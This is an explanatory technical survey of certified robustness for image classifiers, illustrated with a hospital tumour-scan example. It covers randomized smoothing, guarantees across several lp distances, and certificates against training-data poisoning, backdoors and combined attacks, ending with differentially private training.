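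Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where ‖δ‖₂ is the l₂ size of the change. In the example, a change of 0.25 cuts the share from 84% to 69%, and a change of 0.50 cuts it to a half, at which point the label can flip. Since f might really have that flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f. With more than two classes, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound for the winning class and p_B an upper bound for every other class.

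The hospital can only estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius it can certify. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the hospital can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.9. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

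### What an l₂ proof is worth against other attackers

The l₂ certificate of about 0.50 also covers every l₁ change up to 0.50, because the l₂ size of a change is never more than its l₁ size. An attacker who changes every number in a 3,072-number image by r makes an l₂ change of r√3,072, or about 55r, so the certificate covers l∞ changes only up to 0.50/55, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

Researchers often test such images against l∞ changes of 8/255. To cover changes of that size, the hospital would need an l₂ radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the base classifier would have to give the winning label to 99.975% of the noisy copies. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an l₂ certificate of radius 0.5 covers l∞ changes of only 0.33/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which partly offsets the problem. Even so, *Laplace-Bridged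 Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the l∞ radii that smoothing can certify as inherently small.

Converting an l∞ certificate to l₁ or l₂ works just as badly. An l∞ certificate of 8/255 lets each input number change by up to 0.031, so the l₁ and l₂ radii it implies are also only 0.031.

Tests with actual attacks show the same gap. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist evasion. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower against attacks under the most damaging distance than against attacks under l∞ alone.

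### An attacker who can choose

A union guarantee, in the sense used so far, bounds what each attacker achieves alone. Suppose l₁ changes fool the classifier on 10% of scans and l∞ changes fool it on a different 10%. A 10% bound holds for each attacker alone, but an attacker who can make either kind of change succeeds on 20% of scans. Work on evasion therefore mostly uses a stricter measure, union accuracy, which is the share of inputs that stay correctly labelled under every listed kind of change. It measures performance against a single attacker who picks whichever change works on each scan.

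For some data, no classifier can score well on this measure. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) gave a simple example in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Let the true diagnosis y be +1 for "tumour" or −1 for "no tumour", with equal probability. Each patient has one strong measurement x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, and d weak measurements, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. One attacker has an l∞ budget of 2η and another has an l₁ budget of 2. They proved that every classifier's error rates against these two attackers average at least 1/2, which is the error rate of a classifier that answers "tumour" for everybody.

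With p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. Two obvious classifiers then have the following accuracies.

| Classifier | No attack | l₁ budget of 2 | l∞ budget of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong measurement | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak measurements | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.3% |

No other way of combining the measurements helps. Suppose the l∞ attacker shifts every weak measurement by 2η towards the opposite diagnosis, and the l₁ attacker flips the sign of the strong one. After the l∞ attack, a tumour patient's strong measurement still usually indicates a tumour, but the weak ones indicate health. A healthy patient's data has the same distribution after the l₁ attack, so any label the classifier gives such data is wrong for one of the two patients.

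This result depends heavily on the budgets, which let each attacker wipe out one whole body of evidence. If the l₁ budget were below 1, the l₁ attacker could not flip the strong measurement, and a classifier that used only that measurement would keep its 95% accuracy against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that evasion is inevitable in practice.

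The conflict also appeared in their experiments, but it was much milder. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with budgets of 4/255 for l∞ and about 7.8 for l₁. Adversarial training against each distance separately gave 71.0% accuracy under l∞ attack and 66.2% under l₁ attack. With no conflict, a single classifier could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the best one they trained reached 61.1%.

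On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against l₁, l₂ and l∞ attacks together went much worse, with only 52% union accuracy. The classifier had learned to ignore any pixel change below a threshold. This stops l∞ attacks, but it also leaves gradient-based attacks with little or no gradient to follow, so the l₁ and l₂ attacks used in training stopped finding the larger single-pixel changes that still fooled the classifier. Attacks that don't use gradients found them. Tramèr and Boneh suggested extending certified defences to several distances as one remedy, though they expected the provable accuracy to be much lower.

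### Filling in the distances between l₁ and l∞

There are infinitely many lₚ distances, and the hospital can't verify each of them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed that it needs to check only the two extremes. Suppose a classifier's label stays the same for every l₁ change up to ε₁ and every l∞ change up to ε∞, and neither ball contains the other. The smallest change that lies outside both balls then has an lₚ size of

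( ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1) )^(1/p)

where d is the number of inputs. Any smaller lₚ change lies inside one of the two balls, so the certificates cover it. This holds for every classifier, but for p above 1 the radius shrinks as d grows. For 3,072 numbers with ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, it gives an l₂ radius of 0.037.

Linear classifiers have a much better guarantee. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels and labels the image a tumour if the sum is positive. Let u be a change in the l₁ ball and v a change in the l∞ ball. If the score is positive after u and after v, it is also positive after any mixture of the two, such as u/2 + v/2, because its score is the same mixture of their scores. So if the label stays the same throughout both balls, it also stays the same on every line segment between them. These segments make up the convex hull of the two balls, which is the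 shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around both.

The hull extends much further than the balls. Croce and Hein give the exact lₚ radius of the largest ball inside it, which doesn't depend on d. When ε₁ is a whole multiple of ε∞, the l₂ radius is √(ε₁ · ε∞). In the same example, it is 0.125, more than three times the radius for a general classifier.

Many neural networks are linear only in pieces. A ReLU network, whose units output either zero or a weighted sum, divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves as a linear classifier within each one. The hull argument works only as far as the edge of the region that contains the scan. Croce and Hein therefore trained networks with a penalty that pushes both the region's edges and the decision boundary away from the training images, in l₁ and l∞ distance at once. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for l₁, 0.1 for l₂ and 2/255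 for l∞, their network had a certified union accuracy of 35.4%. None of the ten other training methods they compared got above 2%. Their strongest attacks left 36.2% of the images correctly labelled, so the certificates were close to the best possible for that network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

This is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem. Croce and Hein's result applies to a scan that already has both certificates, while the theorem describes data on which no classifier could have both for most inputs.

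The hull also helps against an attacker who blends two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh considered one who splits his budget between an l₁ change and an l∞ change. They proved that blending gains him nothing against a linear classifier, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

When two attackers alter the same scan, each with a full budget, their changes add up to u + v, which can lie outside the hull. Separate certificates for u and v therefore do not give a joint guarantee. But u + v is the midpoint between 2u and 2v, so for a classifier that is linear over the whole range, certificates at twice each radius would be enough to cover both attackers in the same run.

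### Training for certificates in several distances

Most work on certified training still deals with one distance. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only l∞ and describes this as standard. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) covers several distances using randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability and require many runs of the classifier per image. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) appear to have the best results without sampling, in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, which they have since revised.

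Their method, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces every pixel with a range of possible values and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. An image passes if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class. Like the earlier checker that bounded a and b separately, this method gives loose bounds, so training aims to produce a network for which they are tight enough.

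For each training image, CURE searches for a damaging l∞ change and a damaging l₂ one, computes bounds in a small box around each, and trains on whichever gives the larger loss. It adds a term that makes the safety margins under the two distances more alike, since an image with a large margin in one distance and none in the other doesn't count towards union accuracy. It also mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that point the same way as the certified ones. With the larger set of radii in the table below, the basic version reached a certified union accuracy of 16.8% on CIFAR-10. The margin term raised it to 23.6%, and the ordinary updates raised it to 26.3%. A separate verifier then checked 1,000 test images, including for l₁ changes, which CURE doesn't train against.

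| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Radii for l₁, l₂, l∞ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| l∞ only, tested by Jiang and colleagues | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 79.2% | 60.3% |
| CURE, from scratch | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 76.0% | 61.2% |
| l∞ only, tested by Jiang and colleagues | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 51.8% | 3.5% |
| CURE, from scratch | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 49.5% | 26.3% |
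| CURE, starting from an l∞ model | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 40.2% | 29.3% |

At the smaller radii, training for several distances makes little difference. It raises union accuracy by 0.9 points over l∞ training, or nine test images, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 3.2 points. At the larger radii, l∞ training has almost no union accuracy, and training on l₂ alone has none, because no image passes the l∞ check. CURE does much better there, but no hospital would accept its accuracy on unaltered images. The version with the highest union accuracy misclassifies six in ten of them, while the ordinary network in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments classified 95.7% correctly.

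Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CURE reached 30.4% certified union accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.25 and 2/255, and 40.4% accuracy on unaltered images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, its best version reached 23.5% certified union accuracy at even smaller radii and 30.5% accuracy on unaltered images, in a test of only 170 images.

The radii are also small compared with those in research that measures accuracy under attack without proving guarantees. *S2O* (2026), for example, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with an l₁ budget of 12, while Jiang and colleagues certify 0.5 or 1. They attribute part of the difficulty to the verification tools, because bounds for l₁ are looser and take more computation than those for l₂ or l∞.

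### Rotation, fog and other unlisted changes

The hospital's first claim did not cover the scan rotated by three degrees, and such changes can fall far outside any lₚ ball that researchers certify. If a small rotation shifts the edges in an image of 3,072 numbers so that 300 of the numbers change by 0.3, the l₂ size of the change is 5.2, ten times the radius in the smoothing example. *Position* (2025) notes that smoothing of this kind guarantees a stable label only under changes that an attacker adds to the input.

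Training against l∞ changes can leave a classifier very weak against rotation. Tramèr and Boneh's l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was right on 71.0% of images under l∞ attack, but on only 8.7% when the attacker could instead choose to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. They also proved a version of their theorem for this pair of attacks. In it, the measurements form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong measurement to any of N positions, where it is hard to tell from the weak ones. A classifier that resists these moves must ignore the strong measurement, and l∞ noise then defeats it. The average error against the two attackers is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

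Training against both kinds of attack raised the CIFAR-10 union accuracy to 65.7%, but it fell to 56.0% when the attacker blended the two, using a smaller rotation and fainter noise. On MNIST, the blend lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. The rubber-sheet argument fails here because a rotation moves pixels instead of adding something to them. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on their constructed data, the blend is strictly stronger even against linear classifiers that give the strong measurement the most weight.

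The hospital can certify rotation directly by treating the angle as an unknown and bounding every pixel over the whole range of angles. Jiang and colleagues ran such checks on networks trained only for lₚ changes. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, they certified 27.8% of CIFAR-10 images with the l∞ network, 34.2% with CURE and 36.6% with the l₂ network. When they combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with a slight shear, CURE rose to 39.6% and the l₂ network fell to zero. For attacks that overwrite a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, both single-distance networks scored zero and the versions of CURE ranged from 0.1% to 16.0%. Training for several distances therefore seems to help with some changes not covered in training, but these figures do not follow from the lₚ certificates. Training for rotation and similar changes carried over poorly to lₚ changes. The best such network had a certified union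 accuracy of 21.5% at the smaller radii, compared with 61.2% for CURE.

Weather is harder to certify because someone first has to define the set N(x). A simple formula for fog mixes each pixel with white, x′ = (1 − t)x + t, for t up to some limit. At t = 0.1, a black pixel moves by about 25/255, three times the largest l∞ radius that Jiang and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10. A verifier could instead check the formula over a range of t, much as it does for angles. But real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so a camera on a foggy road could still produce images that the certificate doesn't cover.

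## Guarantees when both training data and test inputs are corrupted

A test-time certificate proves that, for a fixed trained model, no allowed change to a scan alters the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong if a clinic has poisoned the training data. A poisoning certificate proves that, for a fixed scan, a limited number of forged records cannot have changed the answer, but it does not cover the case where a client altered the scan before uploading it. Having one certificate of each kind does not guarantee safety for a hospital that faces both attackers.

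### Two true certificates and a missed tumour

The classifier from the earlier example reports a tumour when a scan's score reaches a threshold. The hospital has now proved that a client can move a score by at most 2, and that clinics that poison the training data can move the threshold by at most 2. A scan scores 4 against a threshold of 7, so the classifier reports no tumour.

Both certificates hold. Without the client's tampering, the score would have been at most 6, still below the threshold of 7. Without the clinics' tampering, the threshold would have been at least 5, still above the score of 4. But if both attackers had used their full budgets, the original score would have been 6 and the original threshold 5, so an untampered system would have found the tumour.

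| | Original scan (score 6) | Altered scan (score 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data (threshold 5) | Tumour | No tumour |
| Poisoned training data (threshold 7) | No tumour | No tumour |

The hospital sees only the bottom right cell. Its test-time certificate compares that cell with the bottom left, and its poisoning certificate compares it with the top right. Neither compares it with the top left, which holds the answer the hospital wants. The hospital could combine the certificates if it had a poisoning certificate for the original scan, but it never received that scan. It would therefore need a poisoning certificate for every scan that the original might have been, which is already a joint guarantee.

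Test-time certificates can protect against some backdoors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some triggers are small changes that fool the model on any input, and a model certified against changes of that size is safe from them. Certification does not help against other triggers, such as a physical object in front of the camera.

Poisoning can also target the certificates. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors whose trigger stops a network from passing its robustness check. One network trained on handwritten digits was 97.8% accurate on ordinary images, with certificates for 90.8% of them. After a defence removed 75% of the neurons to try to erase the backdoor, only 38.0% of images with the trigger got a certificate. If the hospital sends every uncertified scan to a radiologist, a client who knows such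 a trigger could use it to overload the radiologists.

### Splitting the training data among voters

Poisoning is easier to bound if each forged record can reach only a small part of the classifier. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, arrange this by splitting up the training data. In the hospital it would work like this:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns a record into a number, assigns each record to one of 50 groups.
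2. The hospital trains a separate model on each group, with fixed random seeds so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. All 50 models vote on each scan, and the hospital reports the most common label.

Each record's group must depend only on the record itself. If the hospital assigned records to groups in order, one inserted record could move all the later ones into different groups. Levine and Feizi group images by the sum of their pixel values.

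Suppose that 33 models vote "tumour", 12 vote "no tumour" and 5 vote "rescan", a label for unreadable images. Inserting or deleting one record changes one group and therefore at most one vote. The worst such change turns a "tumour" vote into a "no tumour" vote, which narrows the lead by two. Ten such changes bring the vote to 23 against 22, and an eleventh would reverse it, so the certificate covers 10 inserted or deleted records. In general, it covers half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up.

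An altered record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the forged version may be assigned to a different group. The same certificate therefore covers only five altered scans. What the clinic puts in those scans doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof already assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of a vote.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against only nine insertions or deletions. They used 250 groups, according to *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), which leaves each model about 200 of the 50,000 training photographs. On MNIST, where a model can learn from fewer examples, they could certify at least half of the test images against over 500 insertions or deletions.

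A clinic that can only change labels is easier to defend against, because every model can learn from all the images without their labels and needs labels only for its own group. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and more than 600 on MNIST. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later modestly improved the certificates for general poisoning by letting the groups overlap.

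None of this limits a client who adds a trigger, such as a white square, to the scan at test time, because the trigger reaches all 50 models, whereas a forged training record reaches only one.

### A test-time certificate for every voter

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) handles the trigger by checking each model's vote separately. The hospital first chooses which changes by the client to guard against, such as changes to any four pixels. It then runs a test-time certifier on each of the 50 models. If the certifier proves that none of these changes alters a model's vote, that vote is certified. Otherwise, *PECAN* assumes that the client can change the vote to any label.

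The number of inserted or deleted records that the prediction can withstand is then

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋

where N₁ is the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of uncertified votes for any label. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If the expression inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate.

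In the vote of 33 to 12, suppose the certifier succeeds for 27 of the "tumour" votes, 9 of the "no tumour" votes and all 5 "rescan" votes. Then N₁ is 27, N₂ is 9 and N₃ is 9, so r is 4. In the worst case, the client changes the nine uncertified votes to "no tumour" and the clinic changes four of the certified "tumour" votes, leaving "tumour" ahead by 23 to 22. The certificate has shrunk from ten records to four, but it now covers both the clinic and the client in the same run.

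A weak certifier can prevent certification even if nobody attacks. If it succeeded for only 20 of the "tumour" votes, N₃ would rise to 16 and N₁ − N₂ − N₃ would be −5, so the hospital could not certify the scan against the client alone.

The formula needs a correction when there are three or more labels. Suppose 23 certified votes say "tumour", 14 uncertified ones say "no tumour" and 13 certified ones say "rescan". The runner-up is "no tumour", which has no certified votes, so the formula gives r = 4. But a client who changed the 14 uncertified votes to "rescan" would make that label win by 27 to 23 without any poisoning. Defining N₂ as the largest number of certified votes for any rival label fixes this.

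Let f_D(x) be the label that the system gives scan x after training on data D. PECAN guarantees that f_D′(x′) = f_D(x) for every training set D′ within r insertions or deletions of D and every scan x′ that the client could make from x. These two cases are opposite corners of the earlier table. The guarantee also works in reverse, which matters because a hospital under attack has only D′ and x′. Zhang and colleagues prove that running the same computation on D′ and x′ certifies that the clean data would have given the same label. That label can still be wrong, because 50 models trained on small groups of untampered data can outvote the models that give the correct label.

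Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN against two known backdoor attacks. BadNets, which stamps small patches on images, had an average success rate of 90.24%, and PECAN cut this to 0.67%. The other attack disguises malware by editing the features that a malware detector relies on most, and PECAN cut its success rate from 66.37% to 2.19%. These attacks got past each half of the defence when it was used alone, both Deep Partition Aggregation and networks trained only for test-time certificates.

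The hospital could split the features instead of the records, as in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), so that each model uses only some of the pixels. If the clinic and the client use the same four pixels for their white square, and the clinic leaves the labels alone, they can affect the votes of at most four models, however many scans contain the square. This works less well if the square appears in a different place each time, because it then changes many more pixels across the scans. Zhang and colleagues list such triggers among those that PECAN covers and the feature-splitting method does not.

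### Adding noise to the training data and the scan

PECAN counts a slightly altered record the same as a completely forged one. If the clinic can make only small changes, perhaps because the hospital would notice large ones, a proof that uses this limit may cover many more records. Randomized smoothing uses such a limit for a single scan by adding noise and taking a vote, and researchers have extended it to training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) added noise to the training features, the labels and the test input, and trained many models on the noisy copies. Weber and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the whole training set in *RAB* (2020).

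As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, RAB's certificates hold only if the combined l₂ size of all changes across the entire training set is within a limit. The largest limit reported for RAB on CIFAR-10 was 3. Changing three colour pixels from black to white reaches that limit.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the attacker by four separate limits:

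- m, the number of training records he may alter
- ε_f, how far he may move the features of each altered record
- ε_l, how far he may move its label (0 for no change, 1 for any change)
- ε_te, how far he may move the test input

The adversary may replace records but not add or remove any. Setting ε_te to 0 gives ordinary poisoning, and setting m to 0 gives evasion. Earlier work usually reported one number, such as how many poisoned records a prediction could withstand. Rose and Oprea instead map which combinations of the four parameters a prediction can withstand, since it may withstand fewer poisoned records when the trigger is larger.

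To cast one vote, the hospital would do the following:

1. Draw a random bag of k records from the training set. Most bags will contain few altered records or none.
2. Add random noise to the features of every record in the bag, and replace some of the labels at random.
3. Add noise to the scan.
4. Train a model on the noisy bag and record its label for the noisy scan.

It repeats this thousands of times and reports the most common label. The distances can be l₁, l₂ or l∞, and the noise can be Gaussian, Laplace or uniform. The hospital can leave out any kind of noise it doesn't need.

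### Turning the attack into three numbers

The attack changes the probabilities of the various noisy bags and scans. Small changes in these probabilities can change the vote only a little, but it is hard to bound how much the probabilities change. With 10,000 records and bags of 50, there are 10,000⁵⁰ ways to draw a bag, and each adds its own noise distribution to the mixture. The exact worst-case argument that Cohen and colleagues used for a single scan requires the ratio between the attacked and unattacked probabilities, which nobody can compute directly for such a mixture.

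Rose and Oprea therefore use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(ν′‖ν) = average over ν of f(ν′/ν)

ν is the distribution of noisy bags and scans without the attack, and ν′ is the distribution with it. The simplest example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and ν′ assign to the same event.

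The certificate comes from a convex relaxation. The set of distributions that real attacks can produce has a complicated shape, so the method replaces it with a larger and simpler one, which contains every distribution within some divergence τ of the original. By a theorem of Dvijotham and colleagues, the hospital then needs to consider only three numbers. Let θ consist of a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, an upper bound on the runner-up's, and the remainder. The hospital looks for the shares ζ that make the winner's lead as small as possible:

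minimise ζ_a − ζ_b, subject to ζ_a + ζ_b + ζ_c = 1 and D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ

If the minimum is above zero, no attack within the limits changes the prediction. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum quickly. The larger set contains every real attack, so the certificates are sound, but it also contains attacks that nobody could carry out, so the method may fail to certify a safe prediction.

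It remains to find τ. The method groups the bags by s, the number of altered records they contain, since with Gaussian noise and l₂ limits the worst divergence depends on the bag only through s. For total variation,

τ = Σ over s of Pr[s] · (2Φ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²)/(2σ)) − 1)

where σ is the noise level and s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n for a training set of n records.

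Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, of which clinics may alter 100, and draws bags of 50 with σ = 0.5. Each altered record may move by 0.5 and the scan by 0.25. A bag contains no altered record 61% of the time and one 31% of the time. With two labels and total variation, the winner needs more than 1/2 + τ of the votes:

| Who attacks | τ | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics only | 0.165 | 66.5% |
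| Client only | 0.197 | 69.7% |
| Both | 0.299 | 79.9% |

A scan with 75% of the votes therefore has a certificate against each attacker alone but not against both. Other divergences can do better than total variation, and the best is the hockey-stick family, which compares probabilities after multiplying one of them by a constant β, much as differential privacy multiplies by e^ε. In this example, it lowers the vote share required against both attackers to about 78%, so 75% is still not enough.

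The bags are essential here because if the hospital trained every model on all 10,000 noisy records, as RAB does, each training set would include all 100 altered records, and τ would be above 0.999999.

### Results and budgets

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and their certificates hold at 99.9% confidence. In their backdoor tests, the attacker could not change labels but could move each altered training record and the test image by an l₂ distance of 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

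When the task was only to distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7, the method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, or about 260 images. RAB gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% was poisoned. To match the method's certificates, RAB would need noise that grows with the square root of the number of poisoned records, which would make the images unreadable.

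Changes to labels are harder to defend against, because the model learns what to predict only from the labels. Rose and Oprea kept the true label with probability 0.9. With two classes only, this improved on plain bagging, which draws random bags without adding noise. For the digits 1 and 7, the certificates covered changes to up to 3.5% of the training set.

These budgets are tiny. An l₂ change of 1 is one pixel going from black to white, so the MNIST tests cover a trigger that consists of a single bright pixel. They don't cover a two-by-two-pixel white square on a black background, which is a change of 2. Covering it would take more noise, because with σ = 0.5 even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models certifies a trigger of at most about 1.6. The advantage over plain bagging also fades quickly as the clinic's budget grows. On MNIST the certificates were much larger at ε_f = 1, but by ε_f =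 2 they were nearly the same as if the clinic could alter its records without limit.

Training thousands of models is another obstacle. Rose and Oprea discuss a hybrid by Saxena and colleagues that takes less computation. It trains one model per group, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, picks one at random for each vote, and adds noise only to the scan. If forged records reach r of the N groups, the total variation is at most r/N + (1 − r/N)τ_te, where τ_te is the total variation from the client's changes alone. With 50 groups, four of them poisoned, and the client from the table, the bound is 0.26. The hospital trains the models once and can reuse them for any number of certificates. *BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, had earlier combined random bags with random changes to features and labels. It took hours to compute certificates that PECAN computes in seconds, and Rose and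 Oprea obtain exactly the same certificates as a special case of their framework.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

All these defences change how the hospital trains its model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses a single model trained in the ordinary way, to find which parameters training could have produced if the data had been different. *FullCert* (2024) likewise certifies training and inference together.

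The analysis follows training step by step from the known initial parameters. At each step it bounds the gradient over every allowed version of the data and every parameter vector that earlier steps could have reached, then updates the bounds on the parameters. The final bounds contain every model the attacker could have produced, and many others. If all these models give a scan the same label, no allowed poisoning changes that label. To cover a backdoor, the hospital also lets the scan vary in this last check.

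The same bounds can answer three questions, depending on which versions of the data they cover.

For poisoning, the bounds cover every training set in which a clinic has altered up to n records, whether by making small changes or by replacing the records with arbitrary data.

For unlearning, the bounds cover every training set with up to n records removed. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to delete her data. If every model within the bounds gives a certain scan the same label, the hospital knows before retraining that removing her records would not change that label.

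Differential privacy requires a further step because it must hold for every training set, not just the hospital's. Sosnin and colleagues apply their bounds to private prediction, which adds noise to a model's answers instead of to its training. The usual amount of noise allows for the largest effect that one record could have in any training set. This is far more than most scans need, since no single record comes close to changing the answer. Smooth sensitivity reduces the noise according to how many records would have to change before any single record could affect the answer. If the bounds show that an answer stays the same when any 20 records are swapped, the sensitivity falls from 1 to at most e^(−20β), where β depends on the privacy level. For β = 0.1, this limit is about 0.14.

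### Where the bounds become loose

Suppose the model is a single number θ, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of ten values. The attacker controls one of the values and can set it anywhere between 0 and 1, so he can shift the average by at most 0.1. The values of θ that he can reach therefore span at most 0.1, however long training lasts.

The update is θ − 0.5(θ − average). The simplest analysis keeps one interval for θ and another for the gradient, θ − average. Like the checker that bounded a and b separately, it does not account for the two varying together. Each step multiplies the width of the interval for θ by 1.5 and adds 0.05. After ten steps the interval is 5.7 wide, more than fifty times too wide, and it keeps growing with each further step.

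Computing a separate bound at each training step also gives the attacker more power than he has. Training usually goes through the data several times, and a real clinic has to commit to one forged version of a record, but the separate bounds allow a different forgery each time the record is used.

Sosnin and colleagues can tighten the bounds by solving an optimisation problem at each step instead of using intervals, but this requires more computation. A large training set also helps, because one forged record then has less influence on each update.

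### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by writing the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. The problem has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker altered each training record, and continuous variables for the altered values and for the parameters after every step. The constraints reproduce the training algorithm exactly, so θ has the same value wherever it appears. A solver then searches for the attack that causes the most errors on the test set.

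Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, and each relaxation it solves gives an upper bound, which is a certificate. When the bounds are equal, the hospital has both the strongest possible attack and an exact guarantee. If time runs out first, the certificate is still valid but may overstate the harm.

An exact answer takes a great deal of computation. All the experiments used a single linear layer and a limit of one hour per problem. One experiment used the Halfmoons dataset, which has 100 artificial training points in two classes. On this dataset, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

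| Method | Changes to training data | Changes to test input | Models to train | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Whole records inserted or deleted | None | One per group (250 for CIFAR-10) | MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs |
| PECAN | Whole records inserted or deleted | Any that a certifier can check | One per group | MNIST, CIFAR-10, malware |
| f-divergence framework | Limited changes to a limited number of records | Limited by distance | 1,000 to 10,000 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
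| Exact certification | Limited changes or full replacement of a limited number of records | Possible, but not tested | One | Linear models with 80 to 320 training records |

Abstract Gradient Training also needs only one model and applies to neural networks. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues say that such relaxations scale better to large models, but on the small datasets they tested, existing relaxations gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting. The true worst-case accuracy was far above 0% in some of these settings, so the zeros came from the relaxations, not the attacks.

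Both the exact method and Abstract Gradient Training assume that the hospital fixes the random seed and the order of the training records in advance. The certificate applies only to that training run, so a hospital that retrains with another seed has to compute it again. The exact method could cover a backdoor by letting the solver alter the test inputs along with the training data, but so far Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues have solved it only for attackers who poison only the training set.

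## Differential privacy as one guarantee against several attacks

Most of the defences above limit how much forged records can change a prediction, but they do not protect the privacy of patients whose records are genuine. Differential privacy was designed to protect those patients by limiting the effect of any one record, and this limit applies to forged records too. A single value of ε therefore gives a bound against several attackers, though some of these bounds are much weaker than others.

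### How private training works

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, describe the standard method, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. In the hospital it would work like this:

1. Draw a random batch of records, including each record independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
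4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Use the result to update the model.
6. After the last update, use a privacy accountant, a method that combines the leakage from all the steps, to compute ε for a chosen δ.

Suppose C is 1 and a patient with a very rare tumour has a gradient of length 40. Clipping reduces the length to 1, so her record can move the sum by at most 1. If ρ is also 1, an attacker who sees the noisy sum and knows everyone else's gradients has an advantage of at most 0.38 in telling whether she contributed. If each batch includes her with probability 1%, this bound falls to 0.0038 for one step, but the leakage accumulates over the many steps of training.

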